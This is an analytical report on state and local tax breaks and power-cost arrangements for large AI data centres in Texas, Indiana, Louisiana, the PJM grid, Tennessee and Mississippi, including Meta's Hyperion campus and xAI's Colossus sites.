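Abilene expects twice as much tax a year as St. Joseph County did. Its abatement needed at least a 42 per cent chance of being decisive to pay for itself, and nearer 74 per cent if the larger estimate is right. The small abatement in 2021 may have had that good a chance, but it is harder to believe that the extension to six more buildings did, since the land, the developer and the power were already in place.

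Misty Mayo, who runs the development agency, called the project a testament to the strength of the local economy. The agency recommends its approach to other towns, including a standing arrangement to renegotiate as projects grow. But the city could also have used such an arrangement to ask companies for more, since they clearly want to be there. When OpenAI and Oracle did not take a planned expansion next door, Nvidia and Meta reportedly showed interest before Microsoft acquired it, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*.

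Opponents argue that residents bear other costs, such as higher rents. Neither they nor the agency's critics have persuaded Abilene to withdraw its abatements. Haskell County, north of the city, has published an abatement agreement with similar terms. It covers a data centre's servers, generators and later upgrades, but not equipment already on the site when the agreement takes effect.

### School funding and who bears the loss

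In both places, the city or county gives up tax revenue that would otherwise benefit its own residents. Whether anyone outside the area also pays depends largely on how the state funds schools, which are among the biggest recipients of property tax.

Texas does not let school districts grant this kind of abatement, so the city's and county's agreements do not reduce the campus's school taxes. Much of the benefit goes to the state, because its funding formula gives a district less aid as its taxable property grows and takes some local revenue from the richest districts. Abilene's schools keep more of the gain from the separate tax that repays their bonds. Their superintendent, John Kuhn, said the projects could lower the average school tax and help the district borrow to modernise its buildings.

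So the formula doesn't spread Abilene's loss across Texas, and if anything it shares some of the gain with the rest of the state. The school-tax breaks that Texas used to give manufacturers did spread the loss, because the state made up much of the revenue that districts lost. A district could approve a tax break largely at other Texans' expense, which is much closer to pork.

Indiana pays for teachers and most other classroom costs out of state taxes, and the amount per pupil does not depend on local property values. Local property taxes pay for school buildings, buses and debt. If an abatement reduces that revenue, the state does not replace it.

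Some of the abatement's cost falls on other property owners rather than public budgets. Indiana limits how quickly most local governments can raise their total property tax, so if Amazon paid in full, part of the money would lower its neighbours' tax rates. The county therefore could not have spent all of the $38 million it gave up in half a year. The tax that Amazon does pay may not reach the schools either, because the campus is in an economic development area and the county can spend tax revenue from it on roads, water and sewer lines for further development.

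Outsiders do pay for the state's share of the subsidies. Texas exempts qualifying data centres from state sales tax. Indiana promised Amazon a 50-year sales-tax exemption and up to $98.3 million in tax credits and grants, according to the state's announcement, carried by Giant FM. The exemption is worth far more than the credits and grants. If equipment makes up the same share of the New Carlisle campus as in Walczak's model, Amazon has installed about $30 billion of equipment there. Sales tax on that equipment, at Indiana's rate of 7 per cent, would be about $2.1 billion, or roughly $300 for each person in the state.

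That is as much as the county's entire 35-year abatement, and Amazon has saved it in about two years. It also fits the theory of pork much better than the abatement does, because almost all the people who share the loss live outside St. Joseph County.

### Indiana's cities begin to refuse

St. Joseph County has not changed Amazon's terms. The equipment tax break continues as long as the company pays at least 125 per cent of the average county wage, which it comfortably does. But the county has become much less willing to accept new projects. In December 2025, after a ten-hour meeting, the council refused to rezone farmland near New Carlisle for another data centre, worth $13 billion.

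Some cities elsewhere in Indiana still want data centres but no longer want to subsidise them. In October 2026 Kokomo announced that Digital Realty, a colocation company, planned a 476-acre campus there without any local tax abatement. Mayor Tyler Moore said the city had "rolled the dice" by insisting on that condition. Digital Realty accepted it, citing the city's skilled workforce and record of completing large projects. Kokomo expects $44 million to $55 million a year in property tax once the campus is complete in 2033, more than twice what St. Joseph County expected from Amazon.

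Justin Ross, an economist at Indiana University, told Gerber that local officials did not understand their bargaining power when data centres first arrived, but have since realised, "We can actually ask for more and get it."

Counties' bargaining power has also grown. When many counties want the same data centre, a company can get them to undercut one another. But 36 of Indiana's 92 counties now have moratoriums or bans, while demand for AI computing has surged. A county that still accepts data centres has fewer competitors, so it can charge more. Each ban may therefore help neighbouring counties by removing a place where a company could threaten to build instead.

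Cities also need the money more than they did. A 2025 state law will reduce local property-tax revenue by more than $1.4 billion by the end of 2028, including a projected $100 million in St. Joseph County. Figg gave this as a major reason for regretting his vote.

The change is far from complete. In August 2026 Governor Mike Braun said that Indiana would no longer offer tax abatements to data centres (Hicks, 2026, *State and local officials speak on data centers*). But local governments grant these abatements, and in September an Indianapolis development commission approved one worth $240 million for Sabey Data Centers. In November, though, a committee of the city's council recommended refusing DC Blox a tax break of about $113 million for its planned $1.8 billion campus (Weddle, 2026, *Committee recommends no tax break for controversial Indianapolis data center*).

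Research has not settled the argument. In October the legislature's fiscal office questioned whether abatements for large businesses and data centres work, and some Republican legislators disputed its findings, according to *Report finds tax abatements may not be effective. Republicans aren't so sure* (Thorp, 2026). In December, *Indiana is offering millions in data center tax breaks* (Beck and Cassel, 2026) reported that a separate state study of data-centre tax breaks lacked the evidence to determine their full financial effect.

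Kokomo offers a more direct test, because Digital Realty agreed to build there without the abatement that officials elsewhere had thought essential. But this is only one project, and the company has not built it yet. It would also still be subsidised, because Indiana exempts qualifying data centres from sales tax on their equipment and electricity.

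## Louisiana: Meta's Hyperion campus and the cost of its power

Louisiana had no sales-tax exemption for data centres when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, came looking for a site in January 2024. By June the state had passed a law written with Meta's project in mind. In December the company announced a $10 billion campus in Richland Parish, a farming area of about 20,000 people in the north-east of the state, where counties are called parishes. The campus houses Hyperion, Meta's largest AI training cluster.

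Meta also needed a great deal of electricity. The utility Entergy Louisiana proposed supplying it with three new gas plants that could run for 30 years or more. Meta's original contract lasts only 15 years, so Entergy's other customers could end up paying the remaining cost.

### How a broadband bill became Meta's tax break

*The behind-the-scenes story* (Riegel, 2025) reconstructs the negotiations over Meta's deal with Louisiana from interviews with 12 people who took part. In early February 2024, two Meta representatives met Governor Jeff Landry, a Republican who had just taken office. Two Entergy executives also attended, as did Phillip DeVillier, the speaker of the state House, and Anne Villa of Louisiana Economic Development (LED), the agency that recruits businesses. Landry knew which company the representatives worked for, but they didn't tell DeVillier or Villa. The representatives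 said the project could not go ahead without a sales-tax exemption for servers and equipment.

The legislature could not consider tax exemptions in that spring's session, but it could vote on rebates. State representative Chris Turner had a bill to refund tax on rural broadband equipment. Turner recalled DeVillier saying he would have to "hijack" the bill and couldn't say why. DeVillier and the state's revenue secretary then rewrote it to cover data centres. At a meeting in the governor's office, the head of LED handed out blank non-disclosure agreements, and the cabinet secretaries and leading legislators there all signed.

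When the new version reached a House committee, only one member seemed to notice the change. The House passed the bill by 83 votes to 4 and the Senate by 35 to 0, according to LegiScan's *LA HB827* (2024). In a special session in November, legislators turned the rebate into an exemption, so companies no longer had to pay the tax and claim it back.

Most of the legislators who voted for this bill apparently didn't know that a local project was at stake, so this was not logrolling, in which legislators knowingly trade votes for local projects. Because the tax law was open to any qualifying company, it hid the project more completely than an earmark could have.

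On the morning of the House vote, the Legislative Fiscal Office's *Sales and Use Tax Rebate for Data Centers* (2024) called the bill an "unconstrained commitment" and warned that it could cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year or more, possibly until fiscal 2059. It estimated that the smallest qualifying project, with $200 million of purchases, would cost the state $8.9 million and local governments $10.2 million. Seven months later, Meta announced a campus 50 times as large as that project.

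### What the tax breaks are worth

The current law, the Louisiana Legislature's *Exemptions; data center facility equipment*, exempts qualifying data centres from state and local sales tax for 20 years, with a possible ten-year extension. Unlike Virginia's exemption, it covers building materials as well as equipment. A company must promise 50 permanent jobs and state that it intends to invest $200 million by mid-2029. If it breaks its obligations, the state can end the agreement and collect the tax.

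The exemption could save Meta about $3.3 billion, according to a Sherwood News estimate reported in *Meta's $10 billion Louisiana data center is getting $3.3 billion in tax breaks* (Angelo, 2026). Sherwood News applied an average sales-tax rate of 9.56 per cent to about $35 billion of AI chips. The true figure is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out building materials and later replacements and because the state has raised its tax rate since the law passed. Louisiana's revenue department could not produce its own estimate because the programme had no history to base one on.

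The $3.3 billion in forgone tax is about $700 for each Louisiana resident. On the Fiscal Office's figures, about $1.8 billion of it would have been local tax, or $88,000 for each resident of Richland Parish. So if Meta would have come anyway, the host parish gives up more revenue than the state government does, whereas pork-barrel spending benefits a locality at the expense of taxpayers elsewhere.

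A separate local agreement reduces Meta's property tax for 30 years. The Northwest Louisiana Finance Authority's *Economic Development Financing Term Sheet* (2024) set the share of the normal tax that Meta would pay, and that share falls as the company invests more.

| Investment | Jobs required | Share of tax paid on land and buildings | Share of tax paid on equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn | 300 | 40% | 0% |
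| $8bn | 450 | 30% | 0% |
| $9.5bn | 475 | 25% | 0% |
| $10bn or more | 500 | 20% | 0% |

Meta would pay no property tax on its chips, whereas Amazon pays 15 per cent of the normal tax on its equipment in Indiana. The term sheet does penalise Meta heavily if it misses its jobs target two years in a row. With 450 jobs instead of 500, it would pay 18 per cent of the tax on equipment and 23.6 per cent on land and buildings until it met the target. If it fell short by more than half, it would pay the full tax. But the target is capped at 500 jobs, however much Meta invests.

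The state also supplied land. In 2006 it had bought 1,440 acres of soybean, grain and corn fields, hoping to attract a Toyota factory that never came. Like the unused Gravina road, the site was a public investment made for a project that was never built. State law didn't allow a sale without public bidding, so Meta took a long lease, and the state promised to work on changing the law.

The evidence that the tax break mattered is stronger in Louisiana than in St. Joseph County, because Meta asked for it before choosing the site. Neighbouring Texas, Arkansas and Mississippi already had similar incentives. But Meta was negotiating when it asked, and it later said it chose the site for its infrastructure, reliable grid, business climate and local partners.

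Entergy expects the campus to produce $2.5 billion in property tax and $50 million in state sales tax. The state forgoes $3.3 billion of sales tax, so the exemption breaks even if it had about a 56 per cent chance of being decisive. That threshold would be higher if the calculation included the property tax that Meta doesn't pay. Given Meta's demand and the alternatives nearby, the exemption may well have had at least a 56 per cent chance.

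The project has since grown much larger. The figures below come from two Louisiana Economic Development announcements, *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana as Site of $10 Billion Artificial Intelligence Optimized Data Center* and the later *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*.

| | December 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $10bn | More than $50bn |
| Floor area | 4m sq ft | Nearly 10m sq ft |
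| Construction jobs at peak | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| Permanent jobs | 500 | 1,000 |
| Investment per permanent job | $20m | $50m |

Jay Morris, a Republican state senator from the region, says the state and the parishes around the campus are gaining revenue. Construction brought in some money early on. Richland's sales-tax receipts rose by about 10 per cent, to $21.3 million, in the year to July 2025, Richland Today reported.

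### Landry's conditions for new exemptions

In June 2026 Landry ordered LED to attach conditions to the exemption. The order, the Louisiana Office of the Governor's *Louisiana Ratepayer and Community Protection Initiative Criteria for LED Certifications*, requires companies to make commitments in eight areas, including jobs, local tax revenue, water use and support for local start-ups. Most importantly, large users must "fully fund" the extra power plants, lines and other infrastructure they need.

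LED's new rules followed in October, according to *Louisiana tightens data center tax breaks* (Baton Rouge Business Report, 2026). Companies can now apply only by invitation. The 17-page application covers power demand, jobs and water use, but it sets no standard penalties for broken promises and doesn't specify how often companies must report, according to *Louisiana tightens data center tax break requirements* (Mckendry, 2026). The Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group, said LED had no clear standard for judging companies' answers about jobs. The agency can still cancel an exemption, though officials may hesitate to impose such a severe penalty for one missed commitment.

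LED also has no power over electricity rates. The Louisiana Public Service Commission, which has five elected members, regulates those rates, and Landry's order does not change its authority.

### Fifteen years of payments for plants that may last forty

In November 2024, Entergy asked the commission for permission to build three gas plants of 754 megawatts (MW) each, at a total cost of $3.2 billion. It also planned a $550 million transmission line. The Lens, a New Orleans news site, reported that the campus would draw twice as much power as the city uses on a hot summer day.

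A utility normally recovers the cost of a power plant from all its customers over the plant's working life. Entergy was proposing these plants because of one customer, Meta, which had signed a 15-year contract. Meta agreed to pay about half of the plants' construction cost over that time, according to AP's *Louisiana's $3B power upgrade for Meta project raises questions*.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposed the plan, wrote in *Entergy Wants to Fast-Track Gas Plants for Meta Data Center* that other customers would have to pay for fuel, the new transmission line, and the remaining cost of the plants if Meta didn't renew its contract. Entergy had acknowledged that it wouldn't need the line without Meta. The company argued that the plants would be among the most efficient in Louisiana and would therefore save other customers money on fuel.

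Kunkel (2025), a consultant for the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA), warned the commission that other customers could face hundreds of millions, and potentially billions, of dollars in extra costs. Experts for the Alliance and the Union of Concerned Scientists wanted a 25-year contract, as the Union explained in *Entergy Doesn't Want Louisianans to Know How Expensive this Gas Project Could Be*.

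In August 2025 Entergy settled with the commission's staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and the Southern Renewable Energy Association, and filed the settlement as the *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025). The commission approved it by four votes to one on 20 August, earlier than planned and over the objections of consumer, environmental and industrial groups, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025).

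Foster Campbell, whose district covers north Louisiana, proposed the approval. According to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session* (2025), he said the settlement imposed "numerous protective conditions" to reduce the risk to other customers. He also pointed to the settlement's range of supporters. Walmart's support carries some weight because the company buys power from Entergy and has no obvious reason to subsidise Meta.

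Davante Lewis cast the only vote against. He told AP that he still didn't know how much electricity the campus would use, whether gas was the cheapest way to supply it, or whether Meta would create the 500 jobs. The commissioners had been able to review Meta's contract but could not reveal its details.

### What would be left to pay

The cost left over when Meta's contract ends depends on how long the plants last. If Entergy spreads the construction cost evenly over their working life, and Meta covers its share for each year of the contract, the amount left is

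cost left = construction cost × (1 − contract length ÷ plant life)

With a 15-year contract and a 30-year plant life, half of the $3.2 billion is left when the contract ends, which fits AP's report that Meta would pay about half. The table shows how a longer contract would change the amount left.

| Contract length | Cost left if plants last 30 years | Cost left if plants last 40 years |
|---|---|---|
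| 15 years | $1.60bn | $2.00bn |
| 20 years | $1.07bn | $1.60bn |
| 25 years | $0.53bn | $1.20bn |

Customers would also pay a return to Entergy's investors on the unpaid balance. If the return and related taxes came to 9 per cent a year, customers would owe $251 million in the year after a 15-year contract ended, made up of $107 million for that year's share of the construction cost and $144 million on the $1.6 billion balance. That averages about $230 for each of Entergy Louisiana's roughly 1.1 million customers, though large industrial users would pay much more than households.

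Customers would get something for this money, because the plants could still produce electricity. If Louisiana needed the power, a half-paid-for plant might be a bargain. The cost would be stranded, meaning customers had to pay for a plant they didn't need, only if the power was worth less than what they owed. But Meta is more likely to leave when power is cheap elsewhere or demand for AI computing has fallen, which is also when the plants would be worth least to everyone else.

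If Meta left after five years, about $2.7 billion of the power plants' construction cost would still be unpaid, minus whatever Meta owed for breaking the contract. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that other customers would pay for the unneeded plants. The public can't easily check this because much of the contract is confidential.

The exit terms became more important in October 2025, when Meta arranged for funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, to own 80 per cent of a joint venture that would develop the campus and lease it back to Meta, initially for four years. The short lease makes the buildings easier to leave, though it doesn't cancel the power contract. In Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC*, opponents asked the commission to investigate.

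### Seven more gas plants

The larger campus needs far more power. Under a second agreement, announced in 2026, Meta would fund seven more gas plants, three large batteries and an increase in the output of a nuclear plant. The ten gas plants, including the first three, would have a combined capacity of 7,540 MW, according to a presentation published by IEEFA (2026).

Phillip May, Entergy Louisiana's chief executive, says Meta will pay the full cost of the infrastructure it needs "during the 20-year term of its service agreement". Entergy expects other customers to save about $2 billion over that time, on top of $650 million from the first agreement. Other customers can save if Meta pays part of the utility's fixed costs, such as those of existing lines and plants, which don't rise much when a new customer arrives.

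Twenty years is better than 15 but still shorter than the life of a gas plant. In *Direct Testimony and Exhibits of Edward Burgess*, prepared for the Alliance and the Union of Concerned Scientists, Burgess (2026) called the net benefits modest for an investment of this size and said existing customers faced substantial risk. The IEEFA presentation put the amount at risk at $24 billion.

Entergy's proposed purchase of another power plant, Cottonwood, could cancel much of the savings. The purchase would add $8 to $13 a month to the average bill, according to the radio station KPEL. The promised savings of $2.65 billion over 20 years come to about $10 a month for each customer. A consultant hired by the commission says Meta's demand is the main reason for the purchase, but Entergy attributes it to general growth and excludes the plant from Meta's payment guarantee. The promise that Meta will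 pay for everything built for it protects customers less if Entergy decides what that includes.

The commission is due to rule on the new gas plants on 16 December 2026, according to Arbaje in *Meta hides data center info as it pushes more risks*.

### How data centres raised costs across the PJM grid

In Louisiana, the possible loss comes from specific plants that Entergy is building for Meta. Data centres can also raise bills without a special contract, as they did in PJM, the grid that serves about 65 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC, including most of Virginia and Ohio.

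PJM pays power plants to be available when demand is highest, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. It sets this payment, the capacity price, in an auction, accepting the cheapest offers of capacity until it has enough. Nearly every plant it accepts within an area receives the same price, and utilities pass the cost on to their customers. When supply is tight, a small increase in demand can raise the price sharply for everyone.

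The table shows the results of four auctions, each covering a year that begins in June. The last column gives estimates by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets.

| Year covered | Price per MW per day | Total cost | Cost due to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $29 | $2.2bn | Not estimated |
| 2025–26 | $270 | $14.7bn | $9.3bn |
| 2026–27 | $329 | $16.1bn | $7.3bn |
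| 2027–28 | $333 | $16.4bn | $6.5bn |

The monitor calculated what each auction would have cost without demand from data centres, including forecast demand from some not yet built. It estimated that this demand added $9.3 billion to the cost for 2025–26, which is nearly two-thirds of the total and about three-quarters of the $12.5 billion increase from the year before. The estimate is often wrongly described as nearly two-thirds of the increase.

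Data centres were one of several causes. Some old plants had closed, and PJM had begun to count gas plants as less dependable in extreme weather. It also left out two Maryland plants that were staying open under special contracts. The monitor estimated that this decision alone added more than $4 billion. These estimates overlap and can't be added together, because supply was so tight that removing any one of several causes would have prevented much of the increase.

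Defenders of data centres also blame the slow growth of supply, with good reason. PJM had taken years to process applications from new power plants, and many approved projects were still unbuilt because of permits, financing or equipment shortages. PJM normally holds its auction three years ahead, but it held the 2025–26 auction less than a year ahead, too late for anyone to build a plant in response. Meeting the same demand would have cost much less on a grid that could add power quickly.

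Both later auctions reached a price cap that Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had negotiated with PJM, and prices would have been higher without it. PJM said the price for 2027–28 would have been about $530, and even at the capped price it bought about 6,600 MW less than its reliability target. The cap also makes it hard to tell whether data centres' influence really fell, because more demand can't raise the price once it reaches the cap.

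This is less clearly a subsidy than the Louisiana case. Data centres pay the same capacity price as other users, and much of the extra money goes to the owners of existing plants. High prices are meant to encourage companies to build more plants. A new factory or a hot summer could raise prices in the same way. Other customers are paying more because of data centres, but no government or utility has chosen to give data centres that money.

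### Rules to make large users pay

Regulators have started requiring large users to pay for the power capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it. Three utilities in the PJM region have such rules.

| Utility | New users covered | Minimum charge | Minimum term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana Michigan Power | 70 MW or more | 80% of contracted demand | 12 years, after a build-up period |
| AEP Ohio | Data centres above 25 MW | 85% of contracted demand | 12 years, including a build-up period |
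| Dominion Energy Virginia, from 2027 | 25 MW or more | 85% for lines, 60% for power plants | 14 years |

Under AEP Ohio's rule, a data centre that reserves 100 MW and uses 40 MW pays as if it used 85 MW. This discourages companies from reserving power for projects they may never build and protects other customers if a project shrinks. Technology companies have also signed federal pledges to cover their electricity costs.

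These rules work well for the cost of lines and plants built for a particular user, but do less to limit PJM's capacity price. Suppose existing customers need 100,000 MW at $30 per MW per day, and new data centres add 5,000 MW and push the price to $270. The data centres pay $1.35 million a day for their own capacity, but existing customers now pay $27 million instead of $3 million. A minimum charge would not reduce that extra $24 million. Data centres could prevent it by adding new power plants or by using less power when the grid is short.

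### Are higher bills easier to notice than a tax break?

The monitor's $9.3 billion comes to about $143 for each person served by PJM, though businesses pay part of it directly. Ohio's sales-tax exemption cost about $130 per resident in 2025. The sums are similar, but almost nobody noticed the exemption's cost until the state published the true figure, while higher power bills soon became an election issue. In New Jersey, where bills rose by about 20 per cent in June 2025, Mikie Sherrill won the governorship that November after promising to freeze electricity rates.

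So people notice the cost more easily on a bill, which means it fits the theory of pork less well. The bill still doesn't show how much of the cost is due to data centres. PJM's customers know that figure only because an independent monitor calculated it, and people who accept the calculation still disagree about the cause.

Louisiana's customers have less information to judge by, because most of the leftover cost of the first three plants would not reach their bills until the 2040s, and would then look like the ordinary cost of running a utility. By then, the commissioners who approved the plants will probably have left office.

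## Memphis and Southaven: xAI's Colossus sites and the priority of speed

Meta relied on a utility to plan and build gas plants for its Louisiana campus, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set up its own. xAI makes the chatbot Grok and became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026. xAI's main data centres are in Memphis, Tennessee, and just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The company sought no local tax break in Memphis. Mississippi let it run gas turbines for months without an air permit, which was probably worth more to xAI than its tax relief.

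Colossus 2, in Memphis, was the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts (MW) of power for its computers. By November, New Carlisle in Indiana had overtaken it, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2's computing capacity, equal to about 1.11 million Nvidia H100 chips, is still greater than that of New Carlisle or Abilene. Anthropic and xAI both use some of it.

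### Seven months from purchase to operation

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the filing for its initial public offering, states, "We believe speed is a competitive advantage." The dates below come mainly from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and *xAI's Colossus 2* by Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | The Memphis chamber of commerce announces that xAI plans to use a former factory |
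| September 2024 | Colossus 1 opens in the factory with 100,000 chips |
| March 2025 | xAI buys a Memphis warehouse for Colossus 2 |
| July 2025 | xAI takes over a former power-plant site in Southaven |
| October 2025 | The first part of Colossus 2 is running, at 239 MW |
| December 2025 | xAI buys a second warehouse, in Southaven |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 reaches 946 MW |

SpaceX says the first chips came online in 122 days at Colossus 1 and 91 days at Colossus 2. It compares these times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100 MW data centre. The comparison overstates xAI's advantage because the benchmark is for building on empty land, and xAI started with a factory and a warehouse. The 91 days also can't cover the whole project because, by Epoch AI's dates, the first cluster at Colossus 2 was running about 226 days after xAI bought the building.

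That was still fast. Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that xAI had done in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months at their Abilene campus.

Moving into an empty building saves little time if a company then waits years for electricity. xAI avoided much of that wait by generating power on site with gas turbines, many of them rented, and adding large batteries. According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, Colossus 1 has 300 MW of grid power and Colossus 2 has none. This approach is expensive. Gizmodo reported that SpaceX disclosed nearly $3 billion of gas turbine purchases.

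### No local tax break in Memphis

In June 2024 the Greater Memphis Chamber (2024) said xAI's project still needed approval from the Economic Development Growth Engine (EDGE), the city and county agency that grants property-tax abatements. But The Daily Memphian's *XAI will not seek local tax incentives* reported that xAI had decided not to seek local incentives. By then the company was already assembling racks of computers.

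ProPublica reported that elected officials had no occasion to review the project because xAI asked for no incentives, and that some learned of it from the news. Epoch AI dates the opening to 2 September 2024. If the 122 days ended then, they began about a month before the chamber's announcement. A public application for a tax abatement could have delayed the work and given opponents a chance to organise.

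xAI's choice doesn't mean that Musk's companies are indifferent to tax. For a data centre in Atlanta, X, his social media company, and xAI won a property-tax cut worth an estimated $10.1 million after X played the city off against Portland, according to Fortune. In Memphis, speed and privacy may have been worth more than an abatement.

Tennessee exempts qualifying large data centres from sales tax on their computers, and a company can use the exemption without going to EDGE. At the state rate of 7 per cent, it is worth $70 million for each $1 billion of equipment. It isn't clear whether xAI uses it.

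xAI's property-tax bill is also lower than the chamber's publicity suggested. The Daily Memphian's *Here's what xAI will pay in property taxes* put the combined city and county bill at more than $30 million and described the low valuation as an informal tax break. xAI was paying tax on $2.2 billion of investment, while the chamber had advertised $12 billion. At the same effective rate, tax on $12 billion would be about $164 million.

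But some of that gap may reflect an inflated or premature investment figure. SpaceX's accounts show that its entire AI business had capital spending of only $6.1 billion in 2023 and 2024 combined. If the assessor was valuing what xAI owned at the start of 2025, xAI could not have had $12 billion of assets in Memphis.

### A factory that taxpayers had already subsidised

The factory building that xAI reused for Colossus 1 had itself been heavily subsidised. In 2010 officials persuaded Electrolux, a Swedish appliance maker, to build it in Memphis. The known subsidies came to $188.3 million, a record for West Tennessee, according to a newspaper investigation summarised by IRE (2011), an association of investigative journalists. They included free land, and the city and county also agreed to cancel most of the property tax for 15 years, WREG reported.

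Electrolux committed to create 1,240 jobs, so the known subsidies were worth about $152,000 per job. The factory opened in 2014. The company later announced that it would close the factory, a decision that affected 530 workers. Electrolux gave up its property-tax abatement, but Tennessee had no right to recover $100 million in state incentives, according to Associated Press' *State*.

Like the land Louisiana bought for Toyota, the Electrolux factory eventually helped a company that nobody had in mind when the government paid for it. This doesn't make the subsidy a good investment in AI, since any large empty building with suitable land and utilities might have served xAI as well.

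### What Mississippi offered

xAI's Mississippi tax relief consists mostly of standard programmes. Bill Cork, who runs the state's development authority, said xAI had not asked for special tax treatment, Corder and Tyson (2026), in *xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven data center*, reported. By contrast, Mississippi's legislature wrote a package around Amazon's project in 2024, with a $215 million infrastructure loan to the host county and a permanent sales-tax exemption, according to Lin (2026), in *What incentives are available to data centers in Mississippi?*.

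| Benefit to xAI | Where | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| State sales-tax exemption | Tennessee | Open to qualifying companies; use by xAI unclear |
| Local property-tax abatement | Tennessee | Not sought |
| Sales, income and franchise tax relief | Mississippi | Open to qualifying companies; sales-tax relief lasts 10 years |
| Reduced local property tax | Mississippi | Individual agreement under a general law |
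| Up to $600 million in bonds for the power plant | Mississippi | State programme; xAI buys the bonds |
| Use of turbines before getting an air permit | Mississippi | Regulators' decision, now in dispute |

To qualify for Mississippi's standard tax relief, a data centre need only invest $20 million and create 20 jobs that pay 125 per cent of the average state wage. xAI is to invest more than $20 billion in Southaven, a thousand times the minimum, according to the governor's office (*Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven*, 2026). If equipment makes up the same share of that sum as in Walczak's model, the state's 7 per cent sales tax on the equipment would be about $1.1 billion, or roughly $370 per resident.

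The development authority did not immediately answer the Associated Press's questions about the cost, according to a report carried by Newsday. The local agreement is also hard to value. State law lets a company pay as little as one-third of its normal property tax for up to ten years on each item, but the percentage xAI pays is not public.

The bonds are a smaller subsidy than their $600 million value suggests. The Mississippi Development Authority's *Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) list X.AI as the purchaser, so the company is effectively lending money to its own subsidiary, MZX Tech. Companies usually use this arrangement to get tax exemptions on the property that the bonds finance. If the whole $600 million were exempt from sales tax, xAI would save $42 million.

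There is little sign of a land subsidy. Bakken, a local reporter, found that xAI had apparently bought the power-plant site for $10, but American deeds often state a token price instead of the real one. DeSoto County News' *Southaven to relocate police, fire training center in land-swap deal* reports that in a later swap, Southaven gave up 51 acres and its police and fire training centre for 69 acres and $40 million to build new facilities. In Memphis, xAI considered building its own plant to cool its computers with recycled wastewater. SpaceX pledges to pay for any new power lines and other grid upgrades its data centres need.

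The order of events suggests that tax relief had little to do with the choice of Southaven for the power plant. The first turbines were running there by September 2025, before the authority approved the bonds in October, considered xAI for the data-centre tax break on 9 December and approved the local property-tax agreement on 30 December. Still, xAI could have expected some of this help, since the main programmes were already law. Tax may have mattered more when xAI bought the Southaven warehouse that December, because the servers inside would be worth far more than the power plant.

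### Twelve months without a permit

The federal Clean Air Act normally requires a major new source of pollution to have a permit before construction starts. Ontiveros and colleagues reported that Mississippi regulators allowed xAI to run turbines in Southaven for up to 12 months without such a permit. Regulators sometimes treat equipment that stays only briefly as temporary or mobile, but these turbines were supplying one of the world's largest data centres.

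xAI had good reason to avoid another fight in Memphis. At Colossus 1 it had installed far more than the 15 turbines it had permission to use, and environmental groups had threatened or taken legal action, according to CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World*. In May 2025 the chamber promised that xAI would put no turbines in Memphis for Colossus 2. Two months later the company had the Southaven site. Epoch AI thinks it may have put the turbines there to get faster approval.

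Southaven's mayor, Darren Musselwhite, gave a more practical explanation in a post quoted by The Daily Memphian. He wrote that the site was ideal for expansion because it had been a power plant and was close to Colossus 2. This is plausible and doesn't conflict with Epoch AI's explanation. A former power plant in Memphis would have been just as convenient physically, but much harder to use after the dispute over Colossus 1.

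xAI's division of the project also suggests that permits mattered more than tax. It kept the servers for Colossus 2 in Memphis, where it had no abatement, and put the turbines in Mississippi. A company trying to reduce its tax bill would have put the servers in the state with the better tax terms. This evidence is limited, because xAI had bought the Memphis building first and may pay no sales tax on servers in either state, but tax alone does not easily explain the split.

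Mississippi then moved quickly on a permanent permit. On 22 December 2025 a state official told the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that upper management wanted the permit ready for public comment by 15 January, according to an email published by Our Tupelo. In March the state's permit board unanimously approved 41 turbines to replace the 27 that xAI was running without a permit, Mississippi Free Press reported.

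If xAI had waited for that decision, it could not have started installing turbines until March 2026, five months after the first part of Colossus 2 was running. It might have shortened that delay by applying earlier or finding other power. Even one month was valuable, as Anthropic has since agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing at Colossus, according to SpaceWar. By comparison, Mississippi's sales-tax exemption may save xAI about $1.1 billion in total, on $20 billion of investment.

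Letting one company pollute before it has a permit is a subsidy that no legislature had to vote on. Ohio officials badly underestimated the cost of their sales-tax exemption, but they at least tried to calculate it, and no comparable estimate exists for this kind of early start. SpaceX recognises that it depends on such decisions, and its filing warns that growth relies partly on rules that permit and support large-scale power generation from natural gas.

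### Who gets the tax and who lives near the turbines

Memphis and Shelby County collect most of the tax on Colossus 2 because the servers are there. xAI paid the county $12.5 million in property tax for 2025, and the county expected almost $28 million as Colossus 2 was added to its tax rolls, according to The Daily Memphian's *Tax revenue from xAI projected to double*. The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, told WREG that a quarter of the city's roughly $12 million (about $3 million) would go to neighbourhoods near the supercomputer for home repairs and other work.

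People in Southaven live closest to the power plant. Their city and county will collect tax from the plant and the new data centre at a reduced rate. One man who had lived in his house for 20 years told the permit board that he no longer wanted to be there because of the noise. In June 2026, residents filed a proposed class action over the noise, and xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to dismiss several of the claims. DeSoto County News' *Residents present petition against xAI to Southaven aldermen* described a sharp divide between the expected economic gains and the neighbours' frustration.

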